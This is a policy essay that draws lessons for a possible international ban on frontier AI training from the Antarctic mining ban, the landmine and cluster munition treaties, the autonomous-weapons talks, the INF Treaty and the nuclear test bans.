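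In October 1989 the Consultative Parties agreed to hold a special meeting on environmental protection, which opened in Viña del Mar, Chile, in November 1990. Delegates considered three main options. Australia and France proposed a new convention, New Zealand proposed a protocol to the Antarctic Treaty, and the United States, Britain and Norway outlined a different protocol. The delegates preferred a protocol because they could write it quickly and add detailed annexes later. They also gave up discussing CRAMRA's liability rules, without which nobody could have applied for a permit. A Norwegian diplomat, Rolf Trolle Andersen, wrote an informal draft that helped them find common ground.

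Japan dropped its support for CRAMRA before talks resumed in Madrid in April 1991, and Britain also moved towards supporting a mining ban. The April session produced a draft that included one. Delegates hoped to adopt the draft in June, on the Antarctic Treaty's thirtieth anniversary, but the United States objected to the rules for reviewing the ban.

The United States objected to a ban that it might never be able to leave, so it wanted a way out after the review date. It was not defending any planned mine, and Congress had already made it unlawful in 1990 for Americans to engage in or finance Antarctic mining. The other governments conceded a way out. President George H. W. Bush announced American support on 3 July, and the Consultative Parties adopted the protocol in Madrid on 4 October 1991. According to the Australian Antarctic Program, the formal negotiations had taken just under a year.

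The Madrid Protocol needed ratification by all 26 states that were Consultative Parties when it was adopted, an even stricter condition than CRAMRA's. It entered into force on 14 January 1998.

### What the ban forbids and how it could end

Article 7 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991) is a single sentence: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The ban includes prospecting, the first stage of mineral activity, which CRAMRA would have allowed without a permit.

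The exception for science is hard to police. Geological research sometimes uses almost the same methods as prospecting. The main difference, as the handbook explains, is that researchers must give notice and make their observations freely available. Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomatic spat spurs renewed push for unambiguous mining ban* (2024) reports that Rosgeo, a Russian state company, announced in 2020 that it had found a potential 70 billion tons of oil and gas. Rosgeo describes its surveys as lawful science, but Alan Hemmings, a specialist in Antarctic governance, calls them prospecting. A ban on AI training with an exception for safety research could produce similar disputes.

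Many people believe that the mining ban lasts 50 years, or that it expires in 2048. It has no expiry date. The misunderstanding comes from Article 25, which makes a review conference available once the protocol has been in force for 50 years. The Consultative Parties passed a resolution in 2016 to correct the error, as recorded in the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*. What changes in 2048 is the procedure for lifting the ban:

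| | Before January 2048 | At a review conference after that date |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting a change | All Consultative Parties must agree | A majority of all parties, including at least 20 of the 26 Consultative Parties of 1991 |
| Bringing it into force | All Consultative Parties must ratify | Three-quarters of Consultative Parties must ratify, including all 26 from 1991 |
| Rules for mining | Must be in force | Must be part of the proposed change |
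| Leaving if the change stalls | No such right in the protocol | Possible three years after adoption, with two years' notice |

Commentators disagree about how much protection remains after 2048. Daily Maverick's *Revelations on Russia's Antarctic oil and gas hunt spark global attention* (2024) calls the claim that only consensus could then lift the ban a "dangerous half-truth". A conference could adopt a change by majority, but the change would not take effect until each of the 26 original states ratified it, so each would keep its veto over ending the ban for everyone.

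The exit clause is the more serious weakness. If a conference adopted an amendment lifting the ban and the amendment had not entered into force three years later, any party could give notice and leave the protocol two years after that. Even if a conference adopted the amendment at the beginning of 2048, no state could use this exit before 2053. A state that wanted to mine would also need wide support, because the exit opens only if the conference has adopted the amendment.

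The requirement for mining rules makes the ban even harder to lift. Article 25 keeps the ban in place unless a binding legal regime is in force that includes an agreed way to decide whether mining is acceptable, and on what conditions. Supporters of mining would therefore have to negotiate what Dodds calls "CRAMRA 2.0", a new regime similar to CRAMRA. Supporters of commercial whaling, by contrast, need only a three-quarters vote.

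Hemmings and Patrick Flamm, writing for the German research institute GIGA (2022), argue that the prospect of a review already encourages interest in Antarctica's resources. They describe the ban as a "general moratorium" and want governments to add an explicit, permanent ban on oil and gas extraction. Their argument is plausible given Russia's surveys, although Russia was among the states that reaffirmed the ban by consensus in 2016.

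### Why the ban succeeded, and how far frontier AI compares

Governments gave up very little by banning Antarctic mining. William Muntean writes in *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, that no country has ever attempted it commercially. He cites a geologist's 2018 estimate that Antarctic oil would be profitable only above $200 a barrel, when the highest price ever reached was about $150. The estimate came decades after the negotiations, so it cannot show what governments expected in 1991. But they did know that the ban would not close any mines or take jobs from any town.

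Governments moved from regulating Antarctic mining to banning it because of public pressure and because two states whose consent was essential refused to accept the regulatory treaty. Governments gave up little by banning mining, since no industry existed, but that does not explain why they changed course. There was no industry during the previous six years either, when the same governments wrote rules to allow one.

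The frontier AI industry already earns money, employs people who would resist a ban, and has bought chips and data centres for models it has not yet trained. Setting a ban's compute threshold above the largest training run so far would recover part of the advantage the Antarctic ban had, because forgoing something that has not begun is easier than stopping it later, as Hemmings and Flamm argue in the case of oil. This advantage shrinks each time a larger model is trained, and investors who have already paid for the next one would still count the ban as a loss.

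Delaying mining also does a state less harm than delaying AI development. A state that waits can still extract the oil under the Antarctic seabed in 2048. But a government that stops training AI may fall behind a rival that continues, and might fear for its security as well as its income. Dodds suggests that the Antarctic negotiators were lucky in their timing, since the Soviet Union was weakening and China had not yet asserted itself in the region. AI negotiators would have to deal with an active rivalry between the two leading countries.

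The veto that Australia and France used would be much less helpful for AI. They could block CRAMRA without starting a mining rush because companies wanted an agreement before they invested. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that companies considered themselves better off with one. Without it, no company could be sure of its right to a deposit, because states disagreed about who owned the land. If a government blocked a treaty to regulate AI training, companies would continue to train under national law.

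Australia could block the Antarctic mining treaty by not signing it. A government would have real blocking power over AI only if it controlled something developers need, such as the most advanced chips or the machines that make them. It could then withhold supplies until others agreed to a ban.

Vetoes can also weaken a ban. The consensus rule let Australia stop CRAMRA, and then let the United States hold up the Madrid Protocol until the text included an exit clause. An AI ban that required every leading state to ratify would let each of them hold it up in the same way, possibly to win much larger concessions.

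The opponents' final advantage was that they had an alternative to CRAMRA. Other governments worried that rejecting it would leave minerals unregulated and endanger the whole Antarctic Treaty system. Australia and France could answer that the same states would negotiate stronger protection within that system, and several drafts were soon available. This is the condition AI comes closest to meeting, because the Scher draft already sets out a detailed ban. But that draft comes from researchers outside government, and no group of states has spent thirty years making joint decisions about AI, as the Consultative Parties had about Antarctica.

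### Did the failed convention help the ban?

*New Trends in the Protection of the Antarctic Environment* (1992) finds it ironic that a ban on mining originated in a convention that permitted it. CRAMRA's tests for acceptable mining, including the capacity to monitor effects and respond to accidents, reappear in the protocol as principles for all activities in Antarctica. Reusing this work probably helped the negotiators finish in under a year.

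CRAMRA also gave its opponents a specific text to attack and a deadline for governments to decide whether to sign. The talks, while they lasted, supported the voluntary restraint on mining, which the Consultative Parties had tied to progress on a regulatory regime.

The case that CRAMRA merely delayed the ban is weaker. Campaigners were asking for a protected continent long before 1988, but governments probably would not have agreed to a ban in 1982. Scientific advisers had told them in the 1970s that the risks were great but not enough to rule out mining from the start, and Britain, Japan and the United States still supported regulation in 1989. Governments spent six years on a treaty that never took effect, but nobody mined in the meantime, so any delay did little damage.

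CRAMRA helped the ban partly because it never entered into force. If it had, the parties could not have amended it for ten years. After that, an amendment would have needed the vote of every Commission member at the meeting and ratification by every Commission member, so one state that favoured mining could have blocked a ban. Any mining scheme already approved would have remained in effect after the amendment.

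On the other hand, Australia might have kept Antarctica closed to mining under CRAMRA by refusing consensus each time a state asked to open an area. But every later Australian government, or some other member, would have had to keep refusing, whereas the Madrid Protocol keeps Antarctica closed without any government having to object.

A regulatory treaty that took six years to negotiate would be a much greater gamble for AI. Companies could train several generations of models in that time, and the industry opposing a ban would probably grow. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing to hold training at its current scale while they negotiated, as the Antarctic powers held back from mining. But the Antarctic powers were asking companies to postpone mining that none of them could yet do profitably.

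## Leaving a forum where every state has a veto

Australia could stop Antarctic mining with a veto because companies wanted a treaty before they invested. Armies can use a weapon without a treaty, so a consensus rule in disarmament talks favours governments that want to keep the weapon. Those governments can accept mild limits and block anything stricter. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions therefore left the forum and negotiated among themselves, under rules that allowed decisions by majority. They adopted both bans, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined either.

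Governments are now testing this route with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. They have discussed these weapons for more than a decade in the forum that failed to ban landmines. In November 2026 they again put off negotiating binding rules.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts or prohibits conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The rules for particular weapons are in protocols, which states accept separately. Every five years the parties, now 128, hold a Review Conference, where they can add a protocol or strengthen an existing one. They decide by consensus.

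Governments block new protocols that they could simply refuse to ratify, probably because a widely supported ban can embarrass states that don't join.

In *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'*, published in World Politics Review after the 2021 Review Conference, the political scientist Charli Carpenter argues that consensus produces rules weak enough for the most reluctant state to accept. Carpenter's example is the protocol on incendiary weapons, which bans firebombing civilian areas but not burning soldiers alive.

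Carpenter still thinks campaigners are right to begin at the CCW, where they can recruit allies even though they do not expect to convert the states that block them. Only states can host a separate treaty conference, and a Review Conference gathers the diplomats who might persuade their governments to host one. A failed Review Conference also shows publicly which states blocked agreement.

### Landmines: the protocol of 1996 and the ban of 1997

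For most of the twentieth century, armies considered anti-personnel mines ordinary, useful weapons. A 1980 CCW protocol restricted them only weakly. Aid and human rights groups working in mined countries then began publishing evidence of the injuries, some of it from field hospitals. In 1992 several of them launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which soon had more than a thousand member organisations. Campaigners also cited studies finding that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars, so a government could believe it would lose little by giving them up.

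The CCW parties revised their mine rules at the first Review Conference, in 1995 and 1996. The amended protocol still allowed armies to use anti-personnel mines under certain conditions. It treated "dumb" mines, which stay dangerous indefinitely, differently from "smart" ones, which disable themselves after a time.

In the same year, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, launched a separate negotiation that became known as the Ottawa process. Its rules removed the veto by allowing decisions by a two-thirds majority and giving full voting rights only to states that explicitly supported a ban. Other states could attend as observers. China, India and Russia stayed away. The United States took part and tried to weaken the text, but it could not block the others.

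After 14 months of negotiations, governments signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. It prohibits using, stockpiling, producing and transferring anti-personnel mines, and requires parties to destroy the ones they have.

The new voting rules explain only part of the result. Belgium had already banned mines at home, the United States had suspended exports, and broad agreement on a ban had formed before the talks left the CCW. The Ottawa process turned this existing support into law, and it would probably have achieved much less if Canada had launched it five years earlier.

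### Cluster munitions: failure in 2006, a ban in 2008

A cluster munition scatters many small bombs over a wide area. Some fail to explode and later kill farmers, returning refugees and children who pick them up. Campaigners called these weapons landmines in all but name so that they would carry the same stigma.

Far fewer states supported new rules this time. Only 25 backed a declaration on cluster munitions that Sweden presented at the end of the 2006 Review Conference. Norway invited governments to negotiate a ban in Oslo despite fears that too few would accept. Several European middle powers were among the supporters, and others followed. Governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008, about eighteen months after the CCW failed to act.

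Carpenter notes that both campaigns left the CCW after a single unsuccessful Review Conference. The cluster munitions case also shows that a separate process can start with a small minority of states, provided one of them is willing to host and pay for it.

### Blinding lasers: a ban that passed by consensus

The CCW has produced one outright ban on a weapon. In October 1995 its parties adopted a protocol that prohibits using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently. They acted before armies were widely using such lasers.

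Sweden and Switzerland had taken up the idea of banning blinding lasers in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then held four meetings of technical, medical and legal experts between 1989 and 1991. It worked mostly by persuading officials and avoided shaming governments in public. The United States at first opposed a ban, but later adopted a national policy against using blinding lasers and became a leading supporter of the ban.

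Negotiators narrowed the ban on blinding lasers to win American support. France and Germany wanted to forbid blinding as a method of warfare, whatever device caused it. The United States and Britain wanted to forbid only weapons designed to blind permanently, and the American version prevailed in a closed meeting. Armies could therefore keep the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, even though these can blind someone by accident.

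A consensus forum can evidently adopt a ban once the leading powers have decided they can do without the weapon, but those powers will also decide how much the ban covers. A consensus ban on AI training might likewise apply only above a compute threshold that no American or Chinese company expected to reach soon.

### Nuclear weapons: a ban without any state that has them

The UN General Assembly called the negotiations for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by majority vote, so the nuclear powers could not block them. Governments adopted the treaty in 2017 and it entered into force in 2021, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution*. No nuclear-armed state has joined it.

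The treaty's supporters argue that it has strengthened the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Carpenter suggests it may be no coincidence that the five permanent members of the Security Council jointly declared soon afterwards that nobody can win a nuclear war. This is weak evidence, because Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had said the same in 1985, more than thirty years before the treaty.

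The main military powers joined neither the nuclear ban nor the landmine ban, but they could fight without landmines, whereas they believe their survival depends on nuclear weapons. A ban that works by embarrassing governments has little chance when they value the weapon that highly.

### Why autonomous weapons fit the landmine model badly

In 2020 the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines. They chose the latter two because diplomats often cite them as precedents and because both ended in a ban, the one on lasers inside the CCW and the one on landmines outside it. They examined how each campaign described the problem, how it pressured governments and the public, and which institution it chose.

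They found that pressure on governments was similar and useful in all three cases. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had about 160 member groups in 66 countries, expert allies and good access to diplomats. Its difficulties came from how the problem was described and which institution was chosen.

Anyone can recognise a landmine and the injury it causes. Autonomy is harder to recognise because it is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and operators can use for one task but not the next. An autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one. Autonomous weapons also leave no characteristic wound, and in 2020 there were no photographs of victims comparable to those that had turned people against mines. The name "killer robots" attracted attention but made the weapons sound like science fiction.

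Rosert and Sauer also thought the campaign relied too much on the claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, an objection that better software might one day answer. They preferred to argue that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They recommended requiring that weapons stay under human control instead of banning a category of weapon that nobody could define clearly.

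They concluded that conditions were not yet right for leaving the CCW. Only 30 of its parties supported a ban, and no government had taken on the role that Canada and Norway played earlier. They suggested changing the CCW from within, since consensus is a tradition that the convention does not strictly require, and the parties could in theory vote instead.

Some of this is out of date. Around 100 countries now want binding rules, well above the third of all states that theorists consider enough for a norm to start gaining wider acceptance. But the theory also requires influential governments among them, and several of the most powerful remain opposed. Majority voting inside the CCW would not solve that problem, because a protocol adopted over American and Russian objections would not bind either country. Rosert and Sauer also acknowledge that they cannot tell from three cases which part of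 a campaign matters most.

Frontier AI training, like autonomy in weapons, is hard to recognise from the outside, since a data centre full of chips might be training a new model or running an old one. A compute threshold would at least give a treaty a numerical definition, which autonomy lacks. But a number makes a poor slogan, and a training run by itself injures nobody, so a campaign against frontier training would have to win support by pointing to predicted harm. The campaign against blinding laser weapons managed this, helped by the fact that everyone already understood blindness.

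### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a group of government experts that first met in 2017. At the 2021 Review Conference most countries wanted to start negotiating a treaty. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing this. The conference agreed only to ten days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures. An American proposal for a voluntary code of conduct attracted little support.

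The supporters were in a stronger position by the next Review Conference. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The expert group had reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument but, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), did not settle whether it would be legally binding.

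Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch (2026) and Stop Killer Robots asked the conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

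The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and finished after four in the morning on 21 November. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 countries backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Diplomats spent hours of the last night on a few words. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations would not accept the verb "negotiate", so the parties settled on a weaker one.

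The resulting mandate gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding instrument remains possible, according to Anews. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

This is a small advance on 2021, because governments have moved from elaborating "possible measures" to elaborating an instrument. But the number of countries calling for new law had meanwhile risen from 40 to around 100, and the added support changed little more than the wording. The remaining opponents could still block agreement under the consensus rule, whereas 86 votes would have been enough under the Ottawa process's two-thirds rule, even if all 128 parties had voted.

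Activists say drones that can strike without human control are already in use in some conflicts. Another two years of talks is therefore worse for supporters of a ban than for the states developing these weapons.

### Large majorities in the General Assembly

The General Assembly decides by vote, so its results better reflect general opinion. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) gives the results for the first two resolutions on autonomous weapons, and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records the third.

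| Final vote in the General Assembly | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The 2025 resolution asked the CCW parties to complete their work on the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the next resolution in October 2026, with 163 states in favour. The ICRC describes this later resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

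These votes probably overstate the support for a ban. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so a government can vote for one without committing to give up a weapon. The 163 states that voted in favour in New York also far outnumber the hundred or so that backed binding rules in Geneva, though this is partly because many UN members do not belong to the CCW.

The Assembly could convene a treaty conference by majority, as it did for nuclear weapons, but has so far chosen not to. According to Human Rights Watch, the 2024 resolution omitted a mandate to negotiate because the United States and a few others strongly opposed one. The Assembly held informal consultations in May 2025 but, after objections from some states, did not agree to a second round in 2026. None of these states had a veto in the Assembly, but the majority seems to have held back because it still wanted them in the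 process.

Carpenter predicted after the 2021 conference that governments would take up a treaty within five years, and that they would do so outside Geneva. Both predictions proved too optimistic. Carpenter had also pointed out that a separate process lacked a host government with enough commitment and money. Two of the seven states that proposed negotiations in 2026 have relevant experience, since Belgium was the first country to ban landmines at home and Ireland hosted the conference that banned cluster munitions. But neither has yet offered to lead a process outside the CCW.

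### What the bans changed for states outside them

These bans have had large effects among their own parties. Ninety-four parties to the landmine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and 32 have finished clearing their land, according to *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

Those 55 million mines came from states that accepted the ban. States outside the treaty, including Russia, China and the United States, have no duty under it to report what they produce or store, so nobody has equally firm figures for them.

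Evidence of restraint by states outside the treaty is mostly indirect. Rosert and Sauer credited the ban with almost completely halting the use, production and trade of anti-personnel mines worldwide. Carpenter wrote that the landmine and cluster munition treaties had dramatically altered the behaviour of non-signatories. The mine treaty does not explain all of this restraint, because the United States stopped exporting mines before the treaty existed. Some governments may also have given up mines because they no longer expected to need them.

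Both judgements also predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and any restraint the bans had created among states outside them did not hold during that war. The clinic reports widespread use of landmines and cluster munitions in the past several years, including in Ukraine. Neither the United States nor Ukraine has joined the cluster munitions ban, so no treaty commitment prevented the United States from supplying Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023.

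The war has also reduced the number of states party to the bans. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the landmine ban in 2025 and 2026, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions ban. Ukraine suspended its participation in the landmine ban in July 2025, which the clinic considers unlawful. All six countries cited national security, and all border Russia, which never joined either treaty.

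Most parties have stayed, including many that face no comparable threat. But the withdrawals show how a state can damage a ban it never joined. A party next to a powerful hold-out has to weigh its promise against what its neighbour is free to do, and the promise is hardest to keep when the weapon would be useful.

### A frontier training ban without the United States and China

Willing governments could probably write a ban on frontier AI training in a year or two if they followed the Ottawa process, excluding opponents from voting and starting from an existing draft. But the leading developers are American and Chinese, so the treaty would mostly forbid training that its parties were not doing.

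A partial landmine ban saves lives because a country that stops laying mines and clears its fields protects the people who live there, whatever Russia does. A partial ban on frontier training would not protect its parties from a superintelligence built elsewhere, and it would not delay one much, because American and Chinese developers could continue their work.

Such a ban could still have some practical effect. Its parties could refuse to host large training runs, which would stop American or Chinese companies from moving them there. This would matter more if either government later restricted training at home. Parties that supply the chip industry could also cut off the hold-outs. The Netherlands, for example, could withhold the most advanced chip-printing machines, which only a Dutch company makes. But a coalition that did this would start an economic conflict with the world's two largest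 economies, and many of its members depend on the United States for their defence. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, cannot normally join UN treaties.

Stigma would probably be weaker for frontier AI than it was for landmines. Military planners could do without mines, and photographs of the wounded made it embarrassing to defend them. Frontier models are popular commercial products, and the governments that host their developers see them as a source of national strength. In this respect a training ban would resemble the nuclear ban more than the landmine ban. Public disapproval might make some researchers and investors reluctant to take part, but it is unlikely to persuade a government that fears falling behind its main rival.

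If American and Chinese models brought large military advantages, countries that had renounced frontier training would face the same pressure to withdraw that Finland and Poland recently faced over the mine ban treaty. Leaving the AI treaty would not help them much, because a country can restart mine production far more easily than it can catch up in AI.

A treaty without the United States and China could therefore limit where frontier training takes place, and possibly affect its cost, but could not stop it. The treaty might be more useful as a finished text for the two countries to join later, after an accident or a change of government. The negotiating states could avoid binding only themselves in the meantime by having it enter into force only once the United States and China had both ratified it. But that would give a veto back to the two states whose resistance led the others to negotiate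 separately.

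## Bans agreed by rival powers that hold the weapon

A ban on frontier training could not work without the United States and China, so the most useful precedents may be those in which leading military powers gave up their own weapons. During and just after the Cold War, Washington and Moscow agreed to ban a class of nuclear missiles, all nuclear tests, biological weapons and chemical weapons. Each ban followed a milder limit, or at least a serious proposal for one. The missile ban lasted about thirty years. The test ban has never legally taken effect, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the biological ban almost from the start. The chemical ban has done best, although some governments have broken it too.

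### From missile ceilings to a missile ban

The first American and Soviet limits on nuclear missiles were ceilings. A 1972 agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side. It did not cover bombers or limit warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains, so both sides could add warheads to each missile. A second agreement, in 1979, allowed each side a combined 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, with no more than 1,320 missiles carrying several warheads. The United States never ratified it. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, both governments promised to respect its limits anyway, but the United States abandoned that promise in 1986.

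Neither ceiling applied to intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Western Europe but not the United States from Soviet territory. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy a new one, the mobile, three-warhead SS-20. NATO decided in 1979 to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and to negotiate in the meantime. The American government's history of the talks, printed with the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1987), records how the proposals changed.

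| Date | Who | What each side could keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | United States | No intermediate-range missiles |
| 1981 | Soviet Union | 300 missiles and aircraft, with British and French forces counted on the Western side |
| Late 1985 | United States | 140 launchers in Europe, with cuts in Asia |
| October 1986 | Both, at a summit in Reykjavik | 100 warheads worldwide, none of them in Europe |
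| July 1987 | Both | None, and no shorter-range missiles either |

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In a statement that September (Reagan Library, 1987), Reagan had called the new American draft a "logical progression" from one that only reduced the missiles to a set number. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

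### Why zero was easier to check than a ceiling

George Shultz, the American secretary of state, argued that a total ban is easier to police than a numerical limit. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification--With Strategic Arms, Job Gets Tougher* reported his argument shortly before the signing, along with an example from the parallel talks on long-range weapons, which aimed to limit each side to about 6,000 warheads. John Rhinelander, a lawyer who had worked on the 1972 agreements, warned that proving a rival did not have 6,001 would be almost impossibly cumbersome.

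The Reykjavik formula would have had the same problem. Its limit of 100 warheads would have let the Soviet Union keep 33 SS-20s in Asia. Spotting one there would not have proved a violation unless the United States knew where all the others were. The Soviet Union could also have kept the factories, crews and test flights that a larger, hidden force would need. Under a total ban, a single missile proves a violation, and nobody has a lawful reason to train a crew or test a replacement.

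Even so, the text of the ban ran to about 200 pages. Inspectors checked each side's declared stocks, watched the missiles being destroyed and could return to declared sites at short notice. A total ban is harder to verify when a permitted weapon looks like the banned one. The Soviet Union continued to build a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked like one from the SS-20, so the treaty let American inspectors watch the gates of the factory at Votkinsk for up to 13 years.

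### What changed by 1987, and what had changed by 2019

The Soviet Union rejected a ban on intermediate-range missiles in 1981, when it would have had to scrap working missiles in return for the United States giving up missiles that did not yet exist. By 1987 the American missiles were in Europe, only minutes from Soviet targets. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet military supported a ban on the longer-range missiles under negotiation because it would remove this threat. Neither side lost much military power, because strategic missiles could hit the same targets.

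Gorbachev had also made concessions that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. In February 1987 the Soviet leadership stopped insisting that a missile deal include limits on American missile defence. It then surprised the Americans by accepting their proposal for intrusive inspections. The change came from Moscow's new willingness to let inspectors in, not from a sudden improvement in cameras or satellites.

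Public opinion also mattered to the Soviet government, even though it did not face free elections. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued in a memorandum that the coming resumption of Soviet nuclear tests would hurt the country's image in Europe, and that a dramatic offer on missiles would repair some of the damage. The historians Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, call the resulting treaty "hugely unequal" but say it was still seen as serving the Soviet national interest.

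The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended on 31 May 2001, but the ban continued, as the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) announced. The United States later accused Russia of developing and deploying the 9M729, a banned cruise missile. The American statement of withdrawal, reproduced in Equipo Nizkor's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019* (2019), dates the alleged violation to at least the mid-2000s. Russia denied the accusation, and its Foreign Ministry (2019) accused Washington of using misleading information to end the treaty. The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019 and withdrew on 2 August. Sixteen days later it test-fired a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have prohibited.

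According to the dates the United States gave, the cheating may have begun only after inspections stopped. Longer inspections might therefore have saved the treaty, but the dates are not proof of this, since inspectors could visit only declared sites. The military situation had also changed. China, which the treaty did not bind, had built a large force of such missiles, and officials in Washington and Moscow had complained that other countries could have weapons that the United States and Russia could not.

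### Nuclear tests: two limits and then a ban

By the early 1960s, nuclear tests in the open air had spread radioactive fallout around the world, and parents worried that it was in their children's milk. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed banning all tests but could not agree on how to check for underground ones, which can resemble small earthquakes. The Kennedy administration eventually asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Nikita Khrushchev offered three. The treaty the three countries signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests lawful.

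In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was very hard to verify because seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from its tremor, which also depends on the local rock. Their estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, so a lawful test could look like a violation. Michael Krepon, in a post listed in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, recalls that the treaty was stuck in the US Senate amid arguments about Soviet cheating. The Reagan administration had concluded that it was not effectively verifiable, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

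The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions of any size, which avoided the problem of measuring their size. Since 1974, the Cold War had ended, and the Soviet Union and the United States had carried out their last tests in 1990 and 1992. Weapons laboratories expected to maintain old warheads with computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. France had provoked protests around the world by testing in the Pacific in 1995. Governments without nuclear weapons had also demanded a test ban when they agreed that year to extend the nuclear non-proliferation treaty indefinitely.

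A test ban also suited the country that had already learned the most from testing. The United States had carried out more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear explosions, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) in *Experts* warned that if the United States resumed full tests, others would follow and could catch up on nuclear knowledge. For the same reason, a ban is less attractive to a country that is behind. India, which had tested only once by 1996, objected that the treaty preserved the established nuclear powers' advantage.

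### The rule that 44 states must ratify

Diplomats negotiated the test ban in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. When India blocked the text, Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty enters into force only 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it, as Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains, so any one of them can block it. These states are the members of the Conference on Disarmament that had nuclear power or research reactors.

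Britain, China and Russia wanted the ban to bind India, Israel and Pakistan too. None of those three has ratified it, and neither has China. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists nine states whose ratifications were still missing at the end of August 2026. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to restore the balance with the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999. The treaty has 179 ratifications, far more than most treaties need, but is still not in force.

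The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, but states have mostly behaved as though it were. They conducted about 40 nuclear tests a year between 1945 and 1996, and fewer than 12 in total since. Only North Korea has tested this century. The habit of not testing has probably done more to bring about this decline than the treaty's legal force, since the treaty only obliges signatories not to defeat its purpose.

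Without the missing ratifications, the treaty cannot enter into force and its on-site inspections cannot begin, although its monitoring stations already operate around the world. Early in 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, which China denies. The available measurements are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association. Tandon (2026), in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, reported that the treaty organisation's head told reporters its stations can detect only explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. This threshold is 300 times smaller than the 1974 limit. A ban on every explosion is clear in law, but states can still suspect each other of explosions too small to identify.

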